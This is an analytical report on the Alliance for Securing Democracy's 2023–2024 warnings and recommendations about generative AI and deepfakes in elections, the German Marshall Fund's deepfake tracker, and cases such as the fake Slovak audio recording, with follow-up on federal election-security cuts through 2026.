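# The Alliance for Securing Democracy on generative AI and deepfakes in the 2024 elections

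## What ASD expected AI to do to elections, August 2023 to February 2024

The Alliance for Securing Democracy (ASD) was a Washington research and advocacy group that studied how authoritarian governments interfere in democracies. It began in July 2017, after Russia's interference in the 2016 US presidential election, as an initiative of the German Marshall Fund (GMF), a think tank that works on US-European cooperation. GMF presented the group as bipartisan in *'Alliance for Securing Democracy' Launches at GMF*. Laura Rosenberger, its first director, had advised Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign on foreign policy, and Jamie Fly, who helped lead it, had worked for the Republican senator Marco Rubio. They planned to study disinformation, financial influence and cyberattacks.

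ASD's best-known early product was Hamilton 68, a dashboard that followed some 600 Twitter accounts to track Russian influence operations. Critics objected that ASD kept the list of accounts secret. In January 2023, internal Twitter documents showed that a senior Twitter official had tried to reconstruct the list and found that only 36 of 644 accounts were registered in Russia. ASD replied that it had always said Russia did not control all of them. ASD had therefore already faced public criticism over its tracking of online manipulation when its staff turned to AI and the 2024 elections later that year.

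Lindsay Gorman, senior fellow for emerging technologies at ASD, wrote about AI itself. David Levine, senior fellow for elections integrity, had run elections in Ada County, Idaho, and wrote about election administrators. Bret Schafer, also a senior fellow, worked on information operations, which are organized attempts to sway opinion through propaganda and fake accounts. Gorman also led GMF Technology, the GMF team that built a tracker of election deepfakes. The tracker counts "instances". An instance is one deepfake, or one campaign of several deepfakes that tell the same story at about the same time.

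On 1 January 2026, ASD merged into the US arm of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD-US), which works on extremism and online manipulation. David Salvo, ASD's last managing director, wrote in *ASD and ISD-US Announce Merger* that the move "marks ASD's end as a formal initiative". Sasha Havlicek, the institute's president, said in its *ISD-US and the Alliance for Securing Democracy announce merger* (2025) that the whole sector had been "significantly weakened".

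### Gorman's article in The Hill

In August 2023, Gorman warned about AI's effect on the election in an opinion article for the Washington political newspaper The Hill, *We can't let AI take over the 2024 election*. Seven AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House the month before, but with no timetable. Gorman proposed election day, 5 November 2024, as the deadline. The article's concern was generative AI, which is machine-learning systems that produce new text, images, audio or video resembling real material. These systems can be used to make deepfakes, which are realistic images, audio or video created or altered with AI, usually to show a real person saying or doing something they did not.

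Campaigns had already begun to experiment with AI. Francis Suarez, the mayor of Miami and briefly a candidate for the Republican nomination, had an "AI Mayor Suarez" chatbot that gave voters canned answers. Ron DeSantis's campaign released a video containing AI-generated pictures of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the government scientist whom many Republicans blamed for pandemic restrictions. A pro-Trump deepfake showed Hillary Clinton endorsing DeSantis because "he does what he's told". Gorman acknowledged that these stunts varied in how deceptive they were. The chatbot's name identified it as AI, and the Clinton clip is close to satire. Only the Fauci pictures really fit the fear that voters will mistake a fake for a record of a real event.

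From these beginnings, Gorman predicted "a wave of automated disinformation". Misleading text had dominated for years, and audio and pictures would probably now join it because the new tools let anyone make convincing fakes. Gorman's example was a fabricated image of ballot stuffing or trouble at a polling place, paired with AI audio that appears to come from a trusted authority. The pair is harder to dismiss than either alone, since the voice seems to confirm the picture.

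Gorman also thought AI could take voter targeting much further than Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy whose use of Facebook data to profile voters around the 2016 election became a scandal. A system would start with profiles of individual voters, test which messages work, and rewrite the winning one for each recipient. With no person checking the output, a candidate could end up promising one thing in one state and its opposite in another. If the system became good enough at reading voters' moods, its suggested wording could become policy positions, and then actual policy after the election. Gorman described this as a worst case for "one day", not a forecast for 2024. A more immediate danger was that scammers could imitate a campaign's calls and emails to collect donations, and that voters who no longer knew which messages were real might disengage or stay home.

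To show how many deepfakes to expect, Gorman cited an estimate from DeepMedia, a defense contractor and AI company, that people would share 500,000 video and voice deepfakes on social media in 2023. *Deepfaking it* (Ulmer and Tong, 2023), a Reuters story from that May, gave the estimate with more context. DeepMedia was developing tools to detect synthetic media, so it stood to gain from alarm about the figure. The estimate was global and covered deepfakes of every kind, not only those about elections. DeepMedia also told Reuters that the price of cloning a voice had dropped from $10,000 to a few dollars within months. The price drop is arguably better evidence for Gorman's case because it bears directly on who can afford to make a fake, whereas very few of the 500,000 deepfakes might be about an election.

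ASD's election handbook repeated the number in February 2024, still as a forecast for 2023, although that year had ended. The computer scientist Siwei Lyu later cited an estimate by the cybersecurity firm DeepStrike of roughly 500,000 online deepfakes in 2023 and about 8 million in 2025 (Lyu (2026)). The two figures for 2023 agree, but they may be the same estimate, repeated from one firm to another. DeepStrike's totals do not isolate elections either, so they support a claim about the growth of deepfakes in general but provide little evidence about politics.

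### The handbook's threat analysis

In November 2023, Levine and Savoia, in *Slovakia's election deep fakes show how AI could be a danger*, cited a fake audio recording that had circulated just before Slovakia's parliamentary election as a warning for the United States. Gorman and Levine (2024) published a fuller analysis for local election officials in February 2024, *The ASD AI Election Security Handbook*. These officials had needed to become cybersecurity experts after 2016 and sources of public health guidance in 2020, often with little extra money, and now they had to deal with AI too.

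The handbook's central claim is that AI amplifies dangers officials had faced in earlier elections. Gorman and Levine describe this effect on cyberattacks against election systems, faked audio and pictures, and the public's belief that an attack has succeeded.

The cyberattack usually starts with phishing, a message that tricks its reader into opening a malicious link or giving up a password. Clumsy English used to give foreign attackers away, but a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes fluently and can produce tailored messages in bulk at little cost. In the handbook's example, a foreign government forges emails from state election officials to local ones. When a clerk clicks on a link, the attacker gains access to the local network and might then reach anything connected to it, such as the voter registration system or the cellular modems that some offices use to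 transmit results. AI could also help an attacker map those systems and find their weak points beforehand.

Gorman and Levine support this with industry figures. Comcast's business division reported that nine out of ten attempts to breach its customers' networks began with phishing, and the security firm Darktrace observed a 135% increase in "novel social engineering" attacks in January and February 2023, as ChatGPT was spreading. Both companies sell security services, and neither figure concerns election offices. Darktrace's figure also doesn't show how many of the messages a language model wrote. The mechanism is plausible without these statistics, but they don't establish how much more often election offices would be attacked.

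But in the handbook, Gorman and Levine judged AI-enabled attacks unlikely to prevent voting or an accurate count where officials use paper ballots, a strict chain of custody and thorough post-election audits. A hacker who gets into a results modem may change the figures the public sees on election night, but officials still have the paper ballots and can check the machines' totals against them in an audit. Gorman and Levine added that there was no evidence that anyone had ever exploited a technical vulnerability to change the outcome of a US election.

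The limit applies to the counting of votes, and Gorman and Levine were much less reassuring about faked audio and pictures, which can influence voters before the count. Voice cloning had improved, realistic images had become easy to make, and social media platforms had a mixed record of enforcing their own labeling rules. They thought a well-timed fake about where to vote, or about the results in a critical jurisdiction, could affect turnout, the running of the election, confidence in it, "or even the election outcome itself". That last claim is the handbook's strongest, and it rests on timing, because fact-checkers need hours or days and a fake released just before the vote may not leave them enough. The Slovak recording illustrates the timing problem, but a clip can reach millions of people without changing how they vote, and the handbook has no evidence on whether such fakes change votes.

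Perception hacking means damaging trust by making people believe that an attack has succeeded, whether or not it has. It requires no access to any system. If a county's website fails for an hour on election night, no ballots are affected, but a fabricated screenshot of "altered totals" could convince people inclined to believe it that the election was stolen. Gorman and Levine suspected that the perception of compromise could do more harm than compromise itself, which is consistent with their confidence in paper ballots. Officials have to tell the public about new threats while "not catastrophizing them", since a warning about weak systems can itself weaken trust. ASD's own warnings that AI may destroy confidence in an election risked lowering that confidence a little.

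### What the handbook forecast for 2024

Most of the handbook's specific forecasts start from the observation that attempts to overturn the 2020 and 2022 elections failed largely because nobody could produce evidence of fraud. Generative AI can fabricate something that looks like evidence, so the next attempts might get further.

Most of the election-denying candidates who lost in 2022 conceded quickly, but a few refused and lacked proof for their claims. Gorman and Levine wrote that a losing candidate in 2024 could use fabricated images or audio to contest the result. Certification is a ministerial duty in many places, meaning that officials have no discretion to refuse, yet some localities refused or stalled in 2022 until the courts stepped in. Faked messages or pictures could give local officials a pretext for refusing, and a judge might even rely on the fakes and cancel a legitimate result.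 Conspiracy theorists had also attacked voting machines since the false claims about the manufacturer Dominion in 2020. AI could supply fake pictures of tampering or make a routine paper jam look sinister, and officials and legislators might then replace the machines with hand counts, which are often slower and less accurate.

This argument about AI assumes that a shortage of convincing evidence held election denial back. That is largely right in court, although courts also test where evidence comes from, and an image of unknown origin would carry little weight. It looks doubtful among the public. According to the handbook's introduction, almost a third of the US electorate still believed the 2020 election was stolen, and they had come to believe it without deepfakes. Better fakes might persuade more people, or might only give existing believers something new to share. Gorman and Levine also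 credit the officials and judges who were willing to uphold results in 2020, and fabricated evidence does not directly remove that willingness.

The reverse danger is the "liar's dividend", the advantage a person gains by dismissing real evidence as an AI fake. Real footage of an orderly vote count, for instance, is less convincing once anyone can dismiss it as synthetic. This can happen without any deepfake, as long as the public knows deepfakes exist. It is one reason for ASD's interest in content authenticity technologies, which attach a record to a file showing how it was made and edited. The main example is Content Credentials, built on an industry standard called C2PA. Such a record can also help people confirm that real footage is real, whereas a detector can only flag fakes.

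Two further forecasts concern the workload and safety of election staff. Since 2020, prominent election deniers had encouraged their followers to flood election offices with public records requests, and before the 2022 midterms, answering them took staff away from preparing for the vote. With generative AI, one person could write and send huge numbers of these requests. Gorman and Levine compared the result to a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which a flood of traffic overwhelms a website. This forecast has had less attention than those about deepfakes, but it is in some ways the most solid in the handbook. Such an attack needs only ordinary text generation, and it can work without deceiving anyone, because an office may have to answer a request even if it knows that a machine wrote it.

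ASD also warned that AI could worsen the harassment of election workers. Shortly before the 2022 midterms, the FBI had warned of high levels of violent threats against them in seven states. After the midterms, threats drove Bill Gates, a supervisor in Maricopa County, Arizona (no relation to Microsoft's founder), to move to an undisclosed location. AI could produce unlimited humiliating or sexualized fakes of such people. Officials were already quitting over abuse, so even fakes that convinced few voters could drive out experienced staff.

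The handbook gives no probabilities for these forecasts. It says that candidates "could" rely on fabricated audio and that requests "could" become overwhelming. This is defensible in a planning document, since officials prepare for what might happen, but it makes the forecasts hard to prove wrong.

### Disagreement inside ASD

ASD's staff differed in how serious they thought the danger was. In the German Marshall Fund's *What to Watch*, a collection of short comments on the presidential primaries, nine people from ASD and GMF described what they would be following. It appeared on 11 January 2024, about four weeks before the handbook.

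Rachael Dean Wilson, then ASD's co-managing director, predicted a "supercharged election". The United States had come through false narratives, political violence and attempted intrusions in 2020 and 2022, and Wilson expected generative AI to make each attacker better at hacking and at flooding platforms with realistic falsehoods. Wilson also expected more attackers, for a reason that did not depend on advances in AI. In an ASD newsletter from the same month, Wilson reasoned that Russia, China, Iran and Cuba had all tried to interfere in the 2022 midterms, which suggested that they considered the risk worth taking.

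Schafer thought it "almost a certainty" that AI-generated content would feature in manipulation campaigns, but was "not certain that it will fundamentally change the threat environment". Schafer worried more about the platforms, which had cut the teams that handle safety and elections. Any decision to remove a post now also carried political risk for the company and for the employee who made it. Schafer feared that in a crisis many companies would lack the resources or the will to act, and gave the example of threats against election officials rather than fakes.

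There was good reason for the concern. *As social media guardrails fade and AI deepfakes go mainstream*, an Associated Press story (Swenson and Fernando, 2023), cited a count by the advocacy group Free Press that X, Meta and YouTube had together dropped 17 policies against hate and misinformation. The three companies had also laid off thousands of people since 2020, including some content moderators, although Meta said it still had about 40,000 people working on safety and security. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2024) reached a similar ranking to Schafer's in February, placing the spread of false and hateful content by social media platforms above the creation of content with AI as the leading technological threat to that year's elections.

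Schafer still thought deepfakes could do harm. That same January, according to another ASD newsletter, Schafer told the Financial Times that more deepfakes would help autocrats, who benefit when people stop believing in objective truth. The rest of the staff did not divide neatly into two camps either. Gorman expected elections around the world to give a "first glimpse" of AI's real effect, a more tentative view than that of the article in The Hill. Levine, who was about to publish a handbook on AI and elections, wrote in *What to Watch* about underfunded offices, unpunished threats and retreating platforms, and did not mention AI.

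The disagreement turns on what had been limiting election disinformation. If good fakes had been scarce and expensive, cheap generation would remove an obstacle, and Wilson was right to expect a different kind of election. Schafer's doubt makes more sense if falsehoods had always been plentiful and their effect depended on whether platforms let them spread. A crude rumor on an unmoderated site could then do as much damage as a cloned voice.

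## What ASD advised election officials, platforms and lawmakers to do

Gorman and Levine ended the handbook with eleven recommendations for election offices: six on training and planning, three on cybersecurity and two on the responsible use of new technology. Hardly any require an office to recognize a deepfake. A well-run office might have followed most of them anyway, and the case for them is that AI makes them more urgent. In an earlier article in The Hill, Gorman advised technology companies, campaigns and the federal government.

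### Training and planning

The handbook first recommends outside expertise to counter AI-written phishing and malware. After hackers tied to the Russian government got into Illinois's voter registration database in 2016, the state started the first "cyber navigator" program, in which security specialists each assess the risks facing election offices in one region. Gorman and Levine wanted other states to copy it and add people who understand AI. Failing that, a state could train its weakest offices or have better-equipped counties help their neighbors.

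ASD also advised giving election staff their own training on what generative AI is, how to spot a fraudulent message and where to report one, followed by a test. The training could cover which details to remove from an office's website, since attackers can use them to personalize phishing emails or cloned voice messages.

Gorman and Levine next recommended a local working group of police, emergency managers, private companies and IT experts, like the one Levine met with before elections in Ada County. The group would plan for trouble and judge whether ordinary defenses were still good enough. They thought the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was very unlikely to have the staff to help every jurisdiction before the 2024 vote, so they advised local offices to find their own problems before asking for help.

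ASD advised election officials to counter faked audio and perception hacking by becoming a trusted source before anything goes wrong. It suggested meeting reporters and offering tours. It also drafted sample statements in which an official explains generative AI, describes how the office is preparing and invites voters to call with questions.

Reading rooms are meant to reduce the flood of public records requests that AI could generate. An office puts copies of the records people ask for most in a room or on a web page, along with its rules for requests and an explanation of what it cannot release. People who find the document they want there don't need to file a request, so staff have fewer forms to review. For online rooms, Gorman and Levine suggested a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs. Reading rooms should save time on honest requests, but they would do much less against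 someone who wants to burden the office. That person can skip the room and have a language model email thousands of differently worded requests for obscure documents. The handbook recommends the rooms only "if resources allow", though a flood would most hurt the offices with the fewest staff.

The last planning measure is to rehearse. An office could invite friendly hackers to attack a mock election with AI-written phishing, or hold a tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through a simulated crisis. *How Election Officials Can Identify, Prepare for, and Respond to AI Threats* (Harris, Norden and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail a tabletop exercise that Arizona held in December 2023 with participants from 14 of its 15 counties. The organizers gave each team too little money for every protection on offer, and teams that bought anti-phishing training did not have to face the phishing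 attack. In one scenario, a cloned voice of a state official told offices to keep polling places open because of a court order that did not exist. By the second day, many participants had started asking callers for credentials and checking instructions in group chats, although people expect tricks in an exercise and may be less careful on an ordinary workday.

### Web addresses, passwords and paper

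A .gov web address protects against impersonation. Anyone can buy a .com or .org address, and before the 2020 election the FBI found numerous fake sites posing as federal and state election sources. AI makes it easier to build a convincing copy of a county's site, so clumsy design is no longer a reliable warning. A .gov ending is harder to fake because the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, gives .gov addresses only to government bodies it has verified. According to CISA's *Gov for election offices*, a senior official must approve each request, and browsers use only encrypted connections to new .gov sites.

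Only 25% of election websites had a .gov address when Gorman and Levine wrote. They wanted as many offices as possible to switch to .gov, which was already free to register, before November 2024. They suggested that states could make the switch compulsory, as Ohio had in 2019 when it required either .gov or .us.

Progress since then has been slow. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, put the share at 31% in 2024, according to Route Fifty's *Elections offices slowly turn to .gov domain in the fight against misinformation* (2024). William Adler, who worked on the analysis, said in StateScoop's *Election offices are slowly adopting .gov domains, report finds* that small offices often have no full-time IT staff to manage the move. He also advised offices to wait until after the November election, because a late change can confuse voters. ASD's timetable was therefore optimistic,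 because a handbook published in February left small offices only a few months to switch safely.

A Minnesota law required cities and counties that run absentee voting to adopt .gov by 1 June 2026, but on 17 February CISA stopped processing new requests because its funding had lapsed. The League of Minnesota Cities warned in *Deadline Approaching* that the deadline remained in place even for cities that could not apply. The lapse ended on 30 April, according to the dates in the Congressional Research Service's *Lapses in DHS Appropriations*. In October, hundreds of Wisconsin jurisdictions were still not using government addresses, according to Shur (2026), in *Hundreds of Wisconsin jurisdictions not using cybersecurity best practices*.

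New lookalike web addresses are easy to register. The security firm Check Point counted about 1,300 newly registered addresses containing "election" and 2,957 containing "vote" in January 2026, according to PBS News' *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* (2026). Many may belong to campaigns or civic groups, but a voter can't tell that from the name.

The handbook's advice on "cyber hygiene" is mostly about passwords. It advises staff to use long passphrases, never reuse them, keep them in a password manager and turn on multifactor authentication. Multifactor authentication usually keeps an attacker out even if a clerk types a password into a fake login page, because the attacker also needs something like a code from the clerk's phone.

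In their ninth recommendation, Gorman and Levine advised election offices to keep paper voter registration cards organized and within reach in case an attack succeeds. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays for the key, and in 2020 it reportedly disabled the voter signature database of Hall County, Georgia. Most states check the signature on a mail ballot's envelope against one on file. Hall County's staff could still do this, but in many cases they had to find the voter's paper card and compare the signatures by hand, which slowed the work. Some offices had since moved their cards to less accessible storage to free up space. Gorman and Levine were concerned that a long delay in processing mail ballots gives people who want to allege fraud something to cite. They expected AI to make ransomware more common and more effective. The Hall County attack predates the current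 AI tools, but the paper cards help whether or not an attack uses AI.

### Filming a voting-machine test

To counter faked pictures and video, Gorman and Levine suggested that well-funded offices with technical skill try out content authenticity technologies. A camera or editing program that supports the C2PA standard adds a record to the file showing when and how it was made, and possibly who made it. It also computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the content, and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Later edits in supporting programs add entries to the record. A viewer's software can recompute the hash, compare it with the signed one and display the file's history.

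ASD proposed using Content Credentials on films of the "logic and accuracy" test, in which officials check before an election that the equipment displays the ballot properly and counts votes correctly. Suppose a county films its staff feeding 100 marked ballots into a scanner, 60 for one candidate and 40 for the other, and the machine reports 60 and 40. The office trims the film, attaches Content Credentials signed in the county's name and publishes it. A voter who distrusts the machines can open the file in a checking tool, which shows that the county signed it, lists the trim and confirms that nobody has changed the film since. If a hoaxer alters the picture to show a 50–50 result, the hash no longer matches and the tool flags it. The hoaxer could make a new film from scratch, but could not sign it with the county's key.

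The check proves who signed the file and that it is intact, but not that the test was honest, since a camera can also record a staged test. A film from October also cannot show what happens to the machine in November, so voters depend on the chain of custody and the audits for that. If the office added the credentials in an editing program because its camera did not support them, the record begins only with that step.

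Many voters would never use the checking tool. Platforms often compress uploaded videos, which can remove the record and leave the county's film looking like any other unsigned clip. Most genuine videos have no credentials either, so a missing record does not show that a film is fake. Even if the record survives, a viewer has to open it and trust the county's signature, and a person who believes the county rigs elections may not. The credentials would probably be most useful to a reporter or judge with a reason to check the original, and an office could help them by keeping the signed file on its .gov site. Gorman and Levine conceded that the technology was "not a silver bullet" and would have more effect once platforms adopted it widely.

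The final recommendation is that election offices should write down what data staff may enter into public AI tools and have a person check everything the tools produce, because a voter guide with an invented deadline would damage the office's reputation. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute at New York University, later surveyed local election officials and found that AI use in election offices had doubled since 2025, mostly for social media posts and graphics, and that more officials wanted guidelines.

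### The advice in The Hill

Besides the election-day deadline for the AI companies' White House commitments, Gorman's article contains four main proposals:

- Policymakers, developers, platforms and news outlets should adopt content authenticity technologies faster.
- Congress and the states should require political content to disclose its use of AI, as the proposed REAL Political Advertisements Act would.
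- Until such laws exist, campaigns could pledge to label their AI-generated content.
- The executive branch should set up a rapid coordination cell, with AI experts, to assess threats to the election and tell the public about them in real time.

Disclosure laws and pledges work on people who put their name to what they publish. They would have covered the DeSantis campaign's pictures of Trump and Fauci, but whoever made the fake Slovak recording would have been unlikely to label it. Gorman's plan depends on the coordination cell and content authenticity to counter anonymous fakes.

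The advice to platforms is much less detailed than the advice to officials. A county clerk gets draft statements, password tips and a suggestion for where to keep paper cards. Platforms get one specific request, to speed up work on content authenticity, which is also addressed to three other groups. The article has no guidance on how fast to act against a fake, how many moderators to keep or what to do on the eve of a vote, although Schafer considered the platforms' retreat a bigger worry than AI. An opinion article has little room for detail, but much of the handbook's advice depends on platforms, because they decide whether a file keeps its credentials and how far a false clip spreads before an official can answer it.

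### The Munich accord

Technology companies signed a joint accord at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. Twenty signed at first, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, TikTok and X, according to PBS News' *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024), and the number later reached 27. The AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) lists eight commitments they made "through 2024", including trying to detect deceptive AI content on their platforms, explaining their policies to the public and working toward machine-readable labels on realistic AI output, with C2PA as one possible standard.

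This came close to what Gorman had asked for, with dates included, but the wording gave companies wide discretion, since they would attach information about a file's origin only "where appropriate and technically feasible". The accord applied to audio, video and images but not to text, so it didn't cover AI-written phishing or records requests. It doesn't mention ASD, and is better evidence that these ideas were circulating than that ASD's advice persuaded anyone.

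Three months later, policymakers and researchers warned that they had not seen enough concrete action, CyberScoop reported. A year after the signing, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) concluded that voluntary commitments could not replace enforceable rules and outside oversight. The Center's researchers explained in *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) that they had taken the companies' written claims as true without verifying them, so even a good rating reflects only what a company reported about itself.

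The evidence on Content Credentials has the same weakness. Adobe described its work on the C2PA standard in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update*, but the companies' accounts there end in September 2024, so they cannot show whether a major platform would preserve the credentials on a county's film in late 2026.

### Federal help after 2024

Gorman and Levine recommended that officials go to CISA for training, help with mock elections, .gov addresses and advice on AI. In 2024 the agency also ran something like the coordination cell Gorman wanted. It set up a war room to exchange intelligence with state and local officials and updated reporters every few hours, as it had in every federal election since 2018, according to a New York Times story quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

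The Trump administration then cut much of this support. In March 2025, it ended federal funding for the Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which had given local offices free security services and threat warnings. The center continued with paying members, which left out many poorer offices. In April 2026, Congress directed CISA to continue the program. But in a letter that Senator Padilla's office (2026) released in September, two Democrats in Congress complained that CISA had not passed on any of the $39.6 million appropriated.

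The administration also cut about 1,000 CISA employees, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *40 days to midterms, election officials say new US cyber plan comes* (2026). CISA published an election security plan on 24 September, 40 days before the vote. Several secretaries of state told the Associated Press that CISA's live tabletop exercises and penetration tests, in which experts try to break into a system, had not been available that year. Minnesota expected to pay private firms about $250,000 for such testing. Kris Warner, West Virginia's Republican secretary of state, was less critical and said CISA had continued to check the state's public websites at no cost.

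Distrust was a problem as well as money. Parks (2026) reported in *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections* that, by June 2026, voting officials feared DHS might try to undermine results President Trump disliked. Officials with that fear have reason to hesitate before letting CISA test their systems. The working groups now look like the most farsighted of the planning measures, because Gorman and Levine proposed them on the assumption that federal help would fall short.

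### AI-assisted hacking in 2026

While federal help shrank, AI became much better at hacking. In 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that can find software flaws even expert researchers miss, and at first gave access only to selected technology firms and infrastructure operators. Derek Tisler, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, argued in The Fulcrum's *Election Officials Have Been Preparing for AI Cyberattacks* that this made an existing kind of threat more serious. Most states already protected their voter registration databases with measures such as multifactor authentication and regular backups. Nearly every vote now had a paper record, while in 2016 a quarter of votes were cast on paperless systems. But 75% of local officials told the Brennan Center that their state or local government had provided nothing to make up for the federal cuts.

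The handbook's cybersecurity advice has become more important, especially its advice on paper records and backups, which let an office recover however the attacker got in. Strong passwords still help against phishing, but an attacker who exploits a software flaw may not need one. Prompt software updates protect against such attacks, but Gorman and Levine mention them only in passing, as one of several ordinary measures for a working group to review. Tisler puts them first in a list of low-cost steps.

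The midterms of 3 November 2026 were an early test. One election office reported failed attempts to hack its online services (DiMolfetta, 2026). The attempts may have failed because defenses had improved or because the attackers were not very good.

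## The deepfake tracker and the cases it recorded

When ASD published its forecasts and most of its advice, the evidence on election deepfakes was limited to a few anecdotes. GMF Technology spent about a year collecting cases, and on 10 October 2024, 26 days before the US election, it launched an online map called "Spitting Images: Tracking Deepfakes and Generative AI in Elections". According to *New tool tracks AI deepfakes ahead of election* (Shapero and Nazzaro, 2024), Gorman wanted policymakers to see how people were actually using AI in elections before deciding what to regulate.

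### How GMF chose what to count

The German Marshall Fund's *Spitting Images* counts deepfakes from 1 September 2023, about a month before Slovakia's parliamentary election. It classes a deepfake as "election-related" if it uses a politician's likeness, if a candidate or party made or spread it, or if it directly concerns candidates, parties or the running of an election. A deepfake can qualify even if it dates from months before the vote. The map covers audio, video and images but not AI-written text, so it excludes the phishing emails and mass records requests that worried Gorman and Levine.

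Because nobody can find every deepfake online, GMF Technology included only those that had attracted attention from the media, experts or fact-checkers. A deepfake qualified if it had received international coverage or a published fact-check. If only a small local paper had reported, say, a cloned voice of a parliamentary candidate, the researchers looked for the original recording and a second source, such as another news outlet or an academic study. They found most of their leads through Google news alerts for countries holding national elections, the AI Incident Database (a public catalog of harms involving AI), research by Check Point and tips from the public.

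The tracker includes sexual deepfakes made of politicians without their consent if they meet the same criteria as other cases. GMF does not link to these deepfakes, or to pages that do, to avoid helping them spread.

GMF marks a recording as contested if people disagree about whether it is AI-generated, and deletes it if it proves genuine. Deleting genuine recordings is sensible for a list of deepfakes, but it removes the evidence of the liar's dividend, which ASD had also warned about. The Munich Security Conference (2024) reports that a candidate in India dismissed an audio clip of himself criticizing his own party as a deepfake, and that independent fact-checkers found the clip authentic. Under GMF's rules, a case like that would be removed from the map once the fact-checkers had settled it.

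### The results

The German Marshall Fund's *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings* counted 133 deepfakes in 30 countries. It found a significant deepfake campaign in 39% of the elections held since autumn 2023. AI-generated audio appeared in 69% of instances, video in 55% and still images in 20%, and 44% combined more than one format. Thirty-six instances were connected with the US election and four with the British one.

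The total of 133 dates from the launch. Shapero and Nazzaro gave it in their newsletter about the new map, and the German Marshall Fund dates the methodology to 10 October 2024 on its *Elections* page. On the project's main page, the Fund describes the map as "continuously updated" but gives the same figure. The total therefore omits the last weeks of the US campaign, although Gorman and Levine had thought fakes released just before a vote could be the most damaging.

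The shares for audio, video and images add up to 144% because instances that combine two media count under both. Of every 100 instances, 56 used one medium and 44 used two, which gives 56 + 88 = 144. Because this closely matches the sum of the shares, few instances, if any, can have combined all three.

The figure for audio includes many of the combinations, which GMF describes as chiefly audio with video. If all of them were, then 25 of every 100 instances were audio alone, 44 were video with a fake voice, 11 were video without AI audio and 20 were images. Stand-alone recordings, the kind that work over the phone, were probably closer to a quarter of the total than to two-thirds. Gorman told The Hill that AI audio was already convincing, while images and video were not. That may partly explain why audio was so common, but a fake video of a politician giving a speech usually needs a fake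 voice as well.

### Which fakes reach the map

The US total is nine times the British one, but the gap may reflect differences in news coverage as well as in the number of deepfakes voters met. The team relied mainly on English-language media and added selected examples from countries that get little coverage in English. American politics gets a great deal of English-language coverage, and the presidential campaign was under way for most of the period, whereas Britain's prime minister called the July 2024 election only six weeks beforehand. A later count by the privacy company Surfshark also leaned toward the US, with American cases making up 37% of its incidents, according to Gibson (2026), in *Surge in election-related deepfakes*. But both counts depend on news reports, so they may share the same bias.

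The bias probably matters less for Britain, where the press writes in English, than for countries where it doesn't. A fake in a regional Indian language might circulate widely without an English-language report, so the 39% is better read as the share of elections in which GMF found a reported deepfake. GMF's summary also doesn't give the number of elections behind the percentage. The result depends on the method, too. IPIE, an international panel of researchers, found AI incidents in 80% of the countries that held competitive national elections in 2024.

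Private messages are another gap. GMF noted that many instances first spread through WhatsApp groups rather than public posts. Outsiders can't search those groups, so a fake gets onto the map only if a member passes it to a reporter or fact-checker, or if it later leaks onto a public site. Because the tracker requires news coverage, it would also miss a deepfake that fooled everyone, since no reporter would suspect it. Conspicuous fakes are much more likely to be included, even if they fooled hardly anybody.

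GMF says the map tracks the "spread and impact" of deepfakes. For each instance, it records the type of media, the dates, the election and country, a description and related news coverage. None of that measures how many people saw a fake or whether it changed anyone's mind. An instance can be anything from a long campaign to a single picture that a few hundred people saw, so even a large rise in the total would not show that voters were seeing more deepfakes.

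GMF acknowledged that many of the fakes, especially the images, were "not necessarily believable" and that their impact was varied and uncertain. It also found that people used AI as much for artistic campaign promotion as to deceive, though the two could blur. This is arguably the most important finding, because it means that many of the 133 cases may never have been meant to fool anyone.

The remark about images describes the technology of 2024. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, October 2026) describes Brennan Center tests in which most of the popular chatbots failed to identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. The tests did not measure whether voters could identify it, but most election images may no longer be as unconvincing as GMF found them in 2024.

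GMF's methodology names the Slovak recordings, which are the reason for the map's start date. Neither the methodology nor the summary of findings names the other cases below, from New Hampshire, Taiwan, Pakistan and Indonesia. All of them appear to meet the criteria, but their inclusion on the map is unconfirmed.

### Slovakia, September 2023

On 28 September 2023, two days before the vote, a recording appeared on Telegram in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to be planning election fraud with Monika Tódová, a well-known journalist. In the fabricated conversation, which lasted a little over two minutes, the voices discussed buying Roma votes, manipulating the count and bribing journalists. Another fake, a few days earlier, had Šimečka describing a secret plan to double the price of beer, according to a Times report in the AI Incident Database.

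Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, reconstructed the first day of the fraud recording. Someone created the file after 10 a.m. At 12:05 p.m., Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister with pro-Kremlin views, forwarded it to his Telegram channel from a private account whose owner investigators could not identify. Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook at about 3 p.m., and his posts drew roughly 50,000 views. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP began work at 3:45 p.m. and published their verdict shortly before 10 p.m., when the clip had been public for almost ten hours.

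According to The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023), an AFP fact-checker estimated that more than 100,000 people saw the clip on Facebook and at least another 30,000 on Instagram. People also forwarded it in chain emails with a transcript, and the Slovak official who investigated it had no access to closed groups. Slovak law bans campaigning in the 48 hours before an election, so the media and the government could not respond to the clip in detail. The police could only post a general warning about AI-generated recordings.

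The voices in the fake paused in odd places, and the sound was so poor that its makers added subtitles. Tódová thought nobody could believe it until friends wrote that their college-educated coworkers did. GMF's judgment that many fakes were unbelievable therefore needs some care, because a fake that sounds absurd to its victim can sound plausible to people who already suspect a fraud.

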